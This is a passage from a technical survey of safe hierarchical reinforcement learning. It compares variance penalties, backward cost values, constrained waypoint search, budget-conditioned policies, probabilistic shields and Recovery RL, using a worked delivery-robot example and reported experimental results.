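The penalty changes how each option picks actions, making an action less likely at the start if its outcome there is erratic. It does not change the rules for ending or choosing an option. Jain and colleagues assume that each option handles its own safety, so the supervisor can still choose by expected return. In their 2021 journal version, *Safe option-critic*, they considered bounding the variance but decided against it because a bound would need assumptions about the environment or a number supplied by the user.

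Their main test was a version of the four-room maze with a slippery patch in one hallway. Ordinary squares gave a reward of 0, and slippery squares gave a random reward that also averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 15. With ψ at 0.1, returns varied less across 50 trials, and the agent mostly used the other hallway. In three Atari games, the best setting of ψ also raised the average score:

| Game | No penalty | Best penalty | Value of ψ |
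|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 2,285 | 2,711 | 0.10 |
| Amidar | 761 | 925 | 0.10 |
| Q*bert | 16,881 | 17,642 | 0.05 |

The spread of scores fell in Ms. Pacman and Q*bert but rose slightly in Amidar. The weight ψ needs careful tuning for each task. In Q*bert, the average score fell to 1,478 at ψ = 0.15 and to 298 at ψ = 0.25, but 0.25 was the best value in the 2018 test of balancing a pole on a cart.

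These experiments show that the penalty steers an agent away from noisy places that offer no better average reward. It is much less effective at preventing harm. The delivery robot counts collisions separately from reward, so they would not affect the penalty. Even if each collision reduced the reward by 50 points, a corridor step with a 0.2% chance of a collision would have a reward variance of about 5, while a harmless slippery square like those in the maze has a variance of 225. A doorway that the robot scrapes on every trip adds no variance. The penalty also applies directly only to the first state and option, and Jain and colleagues left extending it to the rest of the episode for future work.

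### Tracking the cost already spent

A trip with several choices needs some account of what earlier choices have cost. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, estimated it with a value function that runs backward in time. An ordinary, forward cost value gives the expected cost from a state to the end of the episode. The backward value gives the expected cost from the start of the episode up to that state, averaged over the ways in which the policy could have reached it. The method then requires, at every state s,

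backward cost(s) + forward cost(s) − c(s) ≤ d

Both values include the cost of the present state, c(s), so the formula subtracts it once. The formula replaces the single limit on the whole episode with a limit that the learner can check in any state. In the long run, the forward and backward processes visit states equally often, so the learner can estimate both values from ordinary experience.

On the robot's trip, the check is stricter than the average limit. Halfway along the corridor, the robot has an expected 0.02 collisions behind it and 0.02 ahead. The sum is 0.04, so the check fails there even if the supervisor uses the corridor only three times in seven. The backward value is an average, so a robot that has already hit three people gets the same estimate as one that has hit nobody, unless the state includes the number of collisions.

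Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, brought backward values into a hierarchical method called HiLiTE. The upper level picks a subgoal and a low-level policy tries to reach it, though they note that options could replace subgoals. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also sets one cost limit per episode in a subgoal hierarchy.

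HiLiTE's upper level does not give each subgoal its own share of the budget, because Pankayaraj and Varakantham saw three problems with doing so. Costs are continuous, so there are infinitely many pairs of subgoal and budget. There is no obvious way to divide the total without being too cautious or too lax. And a low-level policy that earns reward for getting closer to its subgoal can stop short of it to save cost.

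They therefore enforced the budget only at the upper level. The low-level policy earns a reward only when it reaches the subgoal, and it maximises that reward minus a weighted cost, so it learns to reach the subgoal at low cost. Its expected cost from the current state replaces c(s) in the formula as the cost of one upper-level choice. The upper-level constraint limits the average of the whole expression over the states in which the upper level chooses. If the robot's supervisor chooses only at the depot, the 3-in-7 policy satisfies this constraint, because the expected total there is exactly 0.02.

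The paper's own proof concerns the estimates. It shows that the upper level's forward and backward processes have the same long-run distribution, so that experience from the forward process can train the backward values. The safety guarantee itself comes from Satija and colleagues. The proof makes two assumptions:

- every low-level run ends after a finite number of steps;
- the states in which low-level runs start follow a fixed mixture of the states that all possible upper-level policies would reach.

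Together, these assumptions ensure the system keeps returning to every reachable state. If a state appears in a fraction a of low-level runs, and no run lasts longer than T steps, the average wait between visits is at most T/a steps. For example, a state that appears in one run in ten, with runs of up to 40 steps, recurs within 400 steps on average. The second assumption is hard to verify while both levels are learning. The constraint works only if the cost estimates are correct, as Pankayaraj and Varakantham acknowledge, and those estimates become outdated as the low-level policy changes.

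Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE in small mazes where each visit to a pit adds 10 to the agent's cost. In a four-room maze with a cost limit of 30, the 2020 method and another constrained method both exceeded the limit. HiLiTE met it with about the same reward as a hierarchical learner that ignored cost. In a second maze, the agent had to fetch a key before reaching the goal. With limits of 60 and 90, the two earlier methods stayed within the limits but earned much less reward. The mazes had subgoals already marked, which helped both hierarchical learners explore. Pankayaraj and Varakantham wrote that the Lagrangian method gives no theoretical or empirical assurance of meeting the constraint, but they did not include it in these comparisons.

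### Searching for a path within the limit

Another way to keep within a budget is to add up the cost of a whole plan before starting it. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) does this with a method called CoSHRL. Its upper level uses a search procedure rather than a learned supervisor to pick waypoints, and one low-level policy travels from each waypoint to the next.

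The low-level policy trains first, on many pairs of nearby start and goal states. It loses one point per step, so the negative of its value estimates the length of the shortest path around obstacles. It ignores cost when it acts, but it learns the distribution of the cost it incurs between any two nearby points. The search then builds a tree of waypoints from the start:

1. It samples a new point near the tree.
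2. It connects the point to whichever nearby waypoint gives the shortest route from the start, considering only connections that pass the cost check.
3. It reroutes other nearby waypoints through the new point where that shortens their routes and also passes the check.
4. When a new point lies near the goal, it saves the route.

After a set number of samples, the search returns the best route it has saved.

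The cost check combines the cost distributions of all segments from the start and computes the conditional value at risk of the total for the worst fraction α of outcomes. If this is above the limit K, the search rejects the connection. Setting α to 1 limits the expected cost, and a small α limits the tail. Only this check uses α and K, so an operator can change either and rerun the search without retraining the low-level policy.

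Combining the distributions in this way assumes that costs in different segments are independent. Suppose each of two segments has a 10% chance of one collision. If the collisions are independent, the worst 10% of trips average 1.1 collisions. If they always happen together, for example because a crowd fills both segments on the same days, the worst 10% average 2, and the check would underestimate the tail cost by almost half.

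The search finds a single route, so it cannot split deliveries between two routes. With a limit of 0.02 on expected collisions, it would accept waypoints up to the middle of the corridor, reject the rest and send the robot by the detour every time. The supervisor in the robot example can also adapt to a new limit without retraining, because its task policies are frozen and their collision rates are known. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the best mix takes the corridor once in seven trips and has an expected return of about 7.43.

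Lu and colleagues proved that the search is certain to converge on the best route within the limit as the number of samples grows, and that any route it returns earlier also meets the limit. They assumed that the estimated path lengths are exact and that routes close to the best one have only slightly higher costs. The guarantee applies to the cost estimated by the low-level policy, so a route can still exceed the limit in practice if the estimates are wrong.

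In a large simulated maze where each step in a hazard costs 1, CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly all runs with limits of 4, 7 and 10, and exceeded them in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. Two constrained learners without a hierarchy, one of them Lagrangian, almost never reached the goal. A harder test made each hazardous step cost 0, 1 or 2 at random and set a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs. SORB is an earlier planner that ignores cost:

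| Method | Mean cost | Worst 90% | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Path length | Runs over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 90% | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 47.8 | 16% |
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 50% | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 48.6 | 11% |
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 10% | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 48.6 | 7% |
| SORB | 8.06 | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 | 53.0 | 30.5% |

CoSHRL met the two looser limits but missed the strictest, with an average cost of 12.11 in the worst tenth of runs. Lu and colleagues attribute the miss to their networks, which represent cost as a set of fixed values and so cut off long tails. A strict limit depends on the tail of the distribution, so this weakness matters more as α gets smaller. In a maze that the agent saw only as images, 2% of runs still had some cost under a limit of zero, so CoSHRL did not enforce a hard constraint there.

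### Policies that receive the remaining budget

In work from 2026, Brahmanage and Kumar train a policy that takes the remaining safety budget as an input, so that it can take more risk when plenty is left and be more careful when little is. The policy picks single actions, with no hierarchy, and learns from recorded data. Their method is relevant to supervisors because it handles the safety limit without a penalty weight.

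The method first ignores reward and learns the lowest expected future cost that any behaviour could achieve, written V*(s) from state s and Q*(s, a) after taking action a in that state. When the remaining budget is b, the policy may take only actions for which Q*(s, a) ≤ b, and it learns to maximise reward among them. The cost estimate no longer depends on the policy that pursues reward, which removes the circular dependency that makes a penalty weight unstable.

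Brahmanage and Kumar prove that subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs works when nothing is random, but this method fails when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the robot leaves the depot with a budget of 0.02 expected collisions. If it hits someone, the collision counts as 1 and the budget drops to −0.98. Every action then exceeds the budget, although an average of 0.02 collisions per trip already allows for one collision in fifty trips.

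Their solution is a soft update:

b′ = V*(s′) + ( b − Q*(s, a) ) / γ

The term in brackets is the slack, the amount by which the budget exceeds the least cost achievable after the action. The policy adds this slack to the least cost achievable from the new state to get the new budget. Without discounting, a robot that sets out on the detour has a slack of 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015. After one step, the least achievable cost is 0.004875, so the new budget is 0.019875 whether or not the robot has just hit someone.

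The proof that this keeps to the limit takes one line of algebra. By definition, Q*(s, a) equals the expected immediate cost c plus γ times the average of V*(s′). If we put that into the update, we get

c + γ E[b′] = b

so the cost of a step plus the discounted budget expected afterwards always equals the budget before the step. Because the policy can never choose an action beyond its budget, its expected total cost stays within the original limit. The theorem requires that some policy can meet the limit and that the estimates of least cost are correct. It bounds the average only. A robot that hits three people on one trip does not lose any budget for it, so the method cannot cap the number of collisions on a single trip.

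Brahmanage and Kumar note that, in random environments, the rule may exclude some policies that satisfy the original constraint. Here it excludes the robot's best policy. Going all the way by the corridor has an expected cost of 0.04, more than the 0.02 available at the depot, so the robot may not take that route even three times in seven, and its return is 7. In a small grid world where the exact optimum was known, the method earned slightly less than the optimum when movement was noisy and matched it as the noise disappeared.

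The method's average cost was within the limit on each of 38 standard tasks, and it had the highest reward of any safe method on 16 of them. Here too, individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. On one task where a simulated robot presses buttons, the cost averaged 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone well over.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on about two years of ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait. They counted a cost whenever the ship came within 555 metres of another. The policy had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the recorded captains, and reached its destination in 88% of tests. One rival method cut the rate to 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships replayed their recorded paths and could not react, so the rates might differ in real traffic.

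*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) passes budgets down a hierarchy. The upper level picks a subgoal, and a learned policy then decides how much of the remaining budget to allocate to it. Allocations are in whole units, from zero to everything left, so the number of choices is finite. Pankayaraj and Varakantham avoided this division of the budget. However, the budget in the 2026 work is a resource to be used up, so the amount allocated is known. When a supervisor allows an option 0.01 expected collisions, the actual number is not known in advance and could be none or three.

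## Estimating whether a chosen policy will finish safely

A supervisor can avoid a dangerous option more easily if it can estimate the danger before the option starts. Ascari and colleagues train a safety critic to estimate the probability that an option started in the current state will finish without an unsafe event. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, makes the supervisor less likely to choose options with a low probability of finishing safely. It extends an earlier shield for single actions.

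### Scoring and reweighting a single action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) computes the safety of an action with a short program in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. In its example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The program needs to model only the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

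The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The denominator in the reweighting formula is the average safety of the original policy's choices in that state. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this average. The gain equals the variance of safety across the policy's choices divided by their average safety. Reweighting therefore helps a lot when some choices are safe and others are dangerous, and very little when all the choices are about equally safe.

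An unsafe action can still get through this shield and earn reward, which makes the learner more likely to choose it again. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unsafe choices to the training objective. In three simple games, their method had about half as many violations as an unshielded learner, and about a quarter fewer than a learner with a shield that treats every action as either safe or unsafe.

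The program looks only one step ahead. Yang and colleagues extended it to two steps in a game with moving ghosts, which cut a normalised count of violations from 0.82 to 0.65. But evaluating the program took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. At that rate of growth, checking a corridor trip of 20 steps would take far too long.

### From one step to a whole option

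Ascari and colleagues keep the one-step program and learn the rest from experience. They define the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T₋₁ ]

Here p₀, p₁, … are the program's probabilities for each step, T is the number of steps, and the average is over all paths the run could take. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given path, safety at one step is independent of safety at the others. For the delivery robot, the corridor policy finishes safely with probability 0.998²⁰ = 0.961, and the detour policy with probability 0.999875⁴⁰ = 0.995.

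The same quantity has a recursive form, much like the Bellman equation:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

The option takes action a and reaches state s′, where it stops with probability β(s′). If it stops, its chance of finishing safely is the chance that the step just taken was safe. If it continues, that chance is multiplied by the chance of finishing safely from s′. Halfway along the corridor, ten steps remain, so the chance of finishing safely is 0.998¹⁰ = 0.980. One step earlier, it is 0.998 × 0.980 = 0.978.

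Working out the average exactly would require a model of where each action leads. The critic instead learns from observed steps by temporal-difference learning. After each step it computes a target,

y = p(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × current estimate at s′ )

and moves its estimate for s a fraction α of the way towards y. Suppose the robot's critic is a table in which every entry starts at 0.5, and α is 1. The first corridor trip corrects the entry for the last step to 0.998, because the option ends there. The second trip corrects the entry before it, and after 20 trips the entry for the depot reaches 0.961.

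The critic can learn this without the robot hitting anyone, since the program supplies the 0.998. That avoids the noise from counting rare collisions. However, the target contains no observed collisions, so experience cannot correct a mistake in the program. If the program instead gave each corridor step a safety of 0.999, the critic would settle on 0.980 at the depot however many people the robot hit.

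### Why the estimate settles

Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursive equation has exactly one solution. Applying the equation to every state at once, starting from any estimates between 0 and 1, reaches that solution after at most N rounds, where N is the largest number of steps the option can take. The proof compares two different sets of starting estimates. After k rounds, the gap between them is at most the original gap times the chance that the option is still running after k steps. That chance is zero after N steps, so the two sets must then be identical.

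The theorem assumes that every option ends within N steps. Without this limit, the equation might have many solutions. Suppose the robot waits forever at a closed door and is perfectly safe at every step. The equation then only requires the estimate to equal itself, so a starting value of 0.5 would never change, even though the correct answer is 1. The theorem concerns exact calculation over a finite set of states, so it does not guarantee that a neural network trained on samples will find the solution.

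The equation depends on the option's policy, its stopping rule, the environment and the safety program, but not on how often the supervisor picks the option. Engineers can therefore train the critic in advance on data collected under any supervisor and keep it when they replace that supervisor. The data must still cover the states where the new supervisor will use each option, and the estimates stay valid only while the task policies are frozen.

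### Reweighting the robot's choice

The supervisor's choices are adjusted by the same rule as single actions, with options in place of actions. Suppose the robot's supervisor picks the corridor 80% of the time. Its new probability is

0.8 × 0.961 / ( 0.8 × 0.961 + 0.2 × 0.995 ) = 0.794

so it still picks the corridor about 79% of the time. Expected collisions per delivery fall from 0.0330 to about 0.0328, which is far above the budget of 0.02. Both routes usually finish safely, so their safety varies too little for reweighting to have much effect.

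The rule does not use a budget, and further training for reward can cancel its small effect. If the supervisor learns to pick the corridor 99% of the time, the shield lowers this only to 98.97%.

The critic's neural network raises its raw output to a power k, called the output power, so that it can represent very small probabilities more easily. k was 4 on one test map and 2 on the other. A higher k does not make the shield stricter, because training still fits the result to the same target and the safety estimates keep the same meaning. A designer could instead change the rule itself by raising the finished safety estimates to a power before reweighting. Bringing the robot's supervisor from 80% down to the 3-in-7 share that meets the budget would take a power of about 48, and a different starting share would need a different power.

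### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in the simulator from *LogiCity* (2024), which lets users set the rules of an abstract city. The agent had to cross a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and received a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Half the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, committed a violation or hit a step limit.

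The large map had 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that was always forbidden, so the safe route at school time required a long detour. The stochastic map had 23 × 23 cells, and at each step the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, regardless of the move it chose. It could therefore fail to turn away when it was close to the pedestrians.

The supervisor had four options, one for each compass direction, each leading to the next intersection. The safety program read sensors for the four neighbouring cells and treated a move as unsafe if it entered a cell with a pedestrian or part of the military zone. All methods used PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, for 500,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds. These were the reductions in violations during training:

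| Map and comparison | Critic trained in advance | Critic trained alongside the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Large, unshielded options | Near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large, options with the Lagrangian method | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic, options with the Lagrangian method | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic, options with a fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic, one-step shield on single actions | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

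On the large map, the one-step shield, unshielded single actions and the fixed penalty had few violations but did not learn to solve the task. On the stochastic map, every method reached a nearly optimal return. The remaining violations were not always negligible. In the tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian version had about 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the stochastic one. If its counts were similar in the final runs, training a critic alongside the supervisor still left roughly 130 violations on the large map and 15 on the stochastic one.

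The near-zero results for critics trained in advance probably leave out some harm. A critic learns that an option is dangerous from runs of that option, so collecting its training data is likely to cause violations too.

The comparisons with the Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty partly reflect the shield's access to the safety rules and sensor readings, since those two methods had to learn about danger from violations. The comparison with the one-step shield is fairer because it had the same rules, but it chose single moves instead of whole trips to an intersection. No comparison combined options with a one-step shield, so the tests do not separate the benefit of estimating long-term safety from the benefit of using options.

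The tests also suited reweighting. With correct rules and noise-free sensors, the program gave each move a safety of either 0 or 1. An option that led straight into pedestrians scored close to 0, and reweighting almost eliminated it. Violations also ended the episode without reward, so even a supervisor that pursued only reward had reason to avoid them. The delivery robot has neither advantage, because both of its routes score above 0.96 and it can still earn 13 points if it collides.

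Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand, and they name learning options safely and testing in more realistic driving simulators as future work. They also assumed noise-free sensors, which matters because Yang and colleagues found that rounding sensor readings to yes or no made the agent less safe, even with sensors that were more than 99% accurate.

### What happens after the option ends

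The recursive equation counts safety only until the option stops. When β(s′) is 1, the term in brackets is also 1, whatever state the option has reached. An option can therefore score well and still leave the robot in a state with no safe way out.

Suppose the robot has a third option, which takes it to a loading bay and finishes safely with probability 0.999. Every way out of the bay crosses forklift traffic and is safe with probability 0.9. The whole trip is safe with probability 0.899, but at the depot the critic scores the loading-bay option above the detour's 0.995. The critic will give the exits low scores once the robot is in the bay, but reweighting the exits cannot make the trip safer if they all have the same score.

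A designer could replace the value of 1 given to a finished option with the chance of continuing safely from s′ under the best later choices. At the depot, the loading-bay option would then score 0.899. This estimate still doesn't depend on how the supervisor chooses options, but it is too high if the supervisor later chooses badly.

Another remedy restricts where options may end. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives each low-level policy a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, the policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with a required minimum probability. Every exit state must also be an entry state for the policies that can follow. If each of three consecutive policies succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.97. The loading bay would fail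 this test if engineers required a success probability of 0.99 from the policies that leave it.

### Blocking options below a threshold

A supervisor can also use the critic's estimates as a mask, which removes every option whose chance of finishing safely is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.98, the robot loses the corridor and always takes the detour:

| Rule | Corridor share | Expected collisions | Return |
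|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 80% | 0.0330 | 9.40 |
| Reweighting | 79.4% | 0.0328 | 9.38 |
| Best mix within the budget | 42.9% | 0.0200 | 8.29 |
| Mask below 0.98 | 0% | 0.0050 | 7.00 |

The mask acts here like a cap of 0.02 expected collisions on each choice, so it meets the budget but earns less than the best mix. Unlike reweighting, it has the same effect however strongly the supervisor prefers the corridor. But a small error in the critic can matter more. If the critic's estimate for the corridor were 0.981 instead of 0.961, the supervisor could send every parcel that way.

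*LISPR* (2020) learns a similar restriction by predicting where each option will succeed and using the prediction to define that option's initiation set. Masks for single actions are more common. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which Ascari and colleagues regard as close to their own method, learns a safety critic for single actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mask kept an agent away from lava on slippery ground, with only a few violations during training. An unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the rule throughout.

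If a crowd fills both of the robot's routes, a fixed threshold can leave it with no option at all. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by allowing the actions closest in safety to the best one whenever none passes the threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold throughout. Their shield allows an action if

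δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

where risk is the chance of a violation and δ is between 0 and 1. The corridor's risk is 3.9% and the detour's is 0.5%, so the shield allows the corridor when δ is 0.1 and blocks it when δ is 0.2. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the eight crossings nearest the exit. The share of training episodes that ended successfully rose from 16% to 71%.

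A threshold, like any limit on each choice, can let small risks add up over a trip. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when some risk is allowed, no shield can both keep total risk within the limit in every environment and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it.

Suppose half the robot's trips start at a front depot and half at a back depot, with the same two routes from each, and the limit on the chance of a collision is 2.5%. A supervisor that takes the corridor only from the front has an overall risk of about 2.2%, which is allowed, while one that takes it from both depots has a risk of 3.9%. The shield cannot distinguish these supervisors when the robot is about to enter the corridor from the front, because it has information only about the present trip. Blocking the corridor would interfere with the safe supervisor,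 but allowing it at both depots would let the other supervisor exceed the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields that give up part of one aim. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the policy's choices add to the safest possible course, and intervenes only when this total exceeds an allowance. With a single depot and a 2% limit, the detour's risk of 0.5% leaves an allowance of 1.5 percentage points. If the supervisor chooses the corridor 80% of the time, it adds about 2.7 points, so the shield sends every parcel by the detour. The shield does not intervene if the supervisor chooses the corridor three times in seven, which adds just under 1.5 points. It can enforce a limit on average risk because it checks the probabilities of the supervisor's choices, not only the option picked on one trip.

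With two depots, the optimistic shield can still exceed the limit, because it assumes the safest behaviour on every trip except the current one. Heck and colleagues' stricter shields add a choice to the list of permitted ones only if the worst policy allowed by the extended list would stay within the limit. The robot could then use the corridor from whichever depot came up first, but not from both.

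In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% risk limit, a simple threshold shield allowed every proposed action, and the risk was 24%. One of the stricter shields, which extended its list as the drone flew, kept the risk to about 16% and allowed 54% of proposed actions. A shield that permitted no avoidable risk allowed only 21%. These shields require a complete model of the environment, whereas Ascari and colleagues designed their critic to work without one.

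## Handing control to a safety policy

A shield over options helps little when every available task policy is dangerous, for example when a crowd surrounds the delivery robot in the corridor. A recovery policy may still get the robot out. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides control between two learned policies, a task policy that pursues only reward and a recovery policy that pursues only safety. The supervisor only decides which of the two acts at each time step, by applying a threshold to the output of a learned safety critic.

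### The risk estimate and the switching rule

The critic estimates Q_risk(s, a), the discounted chance of a later violation if the system takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. It obeys a recursion like the Bellman equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) ends the calculation at the first violation, because episodes stop there. When the discount γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability of a violation in the rest of the episode.

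At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If Q_risk for that action is at most a threshold ε, the system executes it. Otherwise, the system executes an action from the recovery policy. The critic trains on the behaviour of the combined system, including these takeovers, so a step towards a crowd can have a low estimated risk if the recovery policy reliably backs the robot out afterwards.

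The recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest Q_risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. In the model-free version, a neural network adjusts its action to lower the critic's estimate. The model-based version uses a learned model of the environment to simulate many sequences of 5 to 15 actions and looks for the one with the lowest total estimated risk.

*Learning to be Safe*, also from 2020, had already used this kind of critic in a method called SQRL. As Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it, SQRL draws actions from the task policy until one passes the threshold, and trains the task policy with a Lagrangian penalty on risk. It has no recovery policy to fall back on when almost every action the task policy might take is risky and drawing again doesn't help.

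### How far ahead the critic looks

The threshold and the discount together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In a physical robot test, Thananjeyan and colleagues set the threshold ε to 0.05 and the discount γ_risk to 0.55. An unavoidable collision five steps away has a risk of 0.55⁵ = 0.0503, just over the threshold. At six steps the risk is 0.028, so even a perfect critic would trigger recovery only about five steps before the collision. In a simulated maze, where ε was 0.15 and γ_risk was 0.5, a perfect critic would trigger it only two steps before the collision.

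A threshold of 0.05 therefore does not limit the chance of a violation per episode to 5%. At the depot, the delivery robot's corridor policy has a 3.9% chance of a collision. A 2% threshold on that chance would block the policy, but with γ_risk at 0.55, the trip's discounted risk is about 0.24%, so it passes. Discounting makes the small risks of later steps almost negligible at the depot, and the discounted risk never rises enough along the way for the safety policy to take over.

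Thananjeyan and colleagues discounted risk because, when they raised γ_risk too far, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that the critic barely distinguished safe places from unsafe ones.

### Learning from staged accidents

A critic needs examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues staged them before training the task policy, so that the policy would cause fewer during its own training. For navigation, they placed the robot at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper lifts one block from among others, they added noise to the controls near the blocks so that the gripper was likely to knock some over. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them in a state that broke the constraint. The recordings don't have to show the task being completed, so data from other tasks in the same environment could also be used.

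The critic and the recovery policy train on this data first and keep learning once the task policy starts. On the block-lifting task, removing the pretraining made performance much worse, while stopping all later updates to both reduced it much less. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good performance, and at the same proportion those would include only about 18 violations.

A physical robot still makes contact with real obstacles during staged accidents. The tests counted violations only from the start of online training, so their totals leave out those from the staged accidents.

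### Why the task policy learns from its own proposals

When the recovery policy takes over, the executed action differs from the one the task policy proposed, and the designer has to decide which of the two the task policy should learn from. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway along the corridor, with ten steps to go and a crowd ahead. The task policy estimates that stepping forward is worth 11.5, so it proposes that action. The recovery policy moves the robot back one step instead.

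If the recorded action is "backed up", the task policy updates its estimate for backing up, but its estimate for stepping forward stays at 11.5. It therefore proposes stepping forward again, and the recovery policy backs the robot up again. If the recorded action is "stepped forward", the task policy learns that proposing this action wastes a step and leaves the robot with eleven to go, which is worth at most 13 − 12 × 0.15 = 11.2. It then learns to propose walking round the crowd, which takes one extra step and is worth 11.35.

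Recovery RL uses the second kind of record, which it calls action relabelling. The task policy in effect learns in an environment where a risky proposal leads to whatever the recovery policy does next. Without relabelling, the system rarely completed the block-lifting task. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from executed actions, because they have to predict what those actions do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends that critics in shielded systems learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal.

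Relabelling makes the task policy depend on the recovery policy it trained with. If engineers later raise the threshold, a step forward that used to trigger a takeover might go ahead, and the task policy's estimate for it would be wrong. Smaller errors of this kind occur during training because the critic and recovery policy keep changing. Thananjeyan and colleagues' informal argument that the task policy will keep improving assumes that both stay fixed after pretraining.

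The right record also depends on the learning algorithm. Recovery RL's task policy uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that some other policy chose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the policy now in training chose every action. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that relabelling biases PPO's updates. They leave the steps under recovery control out of the policy update, but still count the rewards that follow them:

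gradient = E[ ( Σ ∇ log π(a | s) ) × return ]

where the sum runs only over the steps that the task policy controlled. They prove that this gives the correct average gradient for the combined system, provided that the recovery policy is fixed and takes over in a fixed set of states.

Part of the harm from relabelling in PPO may come from noise rather than bias. When a takeover depends only on the state, the discarded proposal has no effect on the outcome, so its contribution to the exact gradient averages zero but still varies between samples.

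### Tests in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks: three with a point moving among obstacles, a maze seen only as images, and two versions of the block-lifting task. They compared it with an unconstrained learner and five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. Every method with a safety critic was given data from the same staged accidents. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method.

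This score exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A method with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation cuts that to 50.5. The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative. On the basic block-lifting task, Recovery RL with model-based recovery had both the most successes and the fewest violations. The model-free version did much worse there. When a second arm moved in and out of the workspace, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best alternative.

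The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, somewhat imprecise cable-driven arms. Using camera images, the robot had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The staged data had 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated the constraint. The test compared Recovery RL with only the unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the better of the two.

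Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not run |

A high percentage means the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, sometimes because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest such a system could call a human supervisor instead. That would not have helped on the surgical robot, where the critic gave no warning before any of the violations.

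### When the critic underestimates the risk

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a doorway where the true risk of going forward is 0.15, but the critic estimates it at 0.08. The threshold is 0.10, so the robot goes forward. In 100 such cases, it collides about 15 times, not the 8 the critic predicted, and the recovery policy is inactive before every collision. With a threshold of 0.07, the recovery policy would take over at this doorway, but it would also stop the robot wherever an estimate of 0.08 is correct. It would still miss dangerous places where the critic estimates the risk at 0.06.

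The switching rule fails here because it uses the estimate without accounting for how reliable it is. As a partial safeguard, Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate. If the second copy's estimate for the doorway were 0.12, the recovery policy would take over. But both copies learn from the same data, so they are likely to be wrong in the same places.

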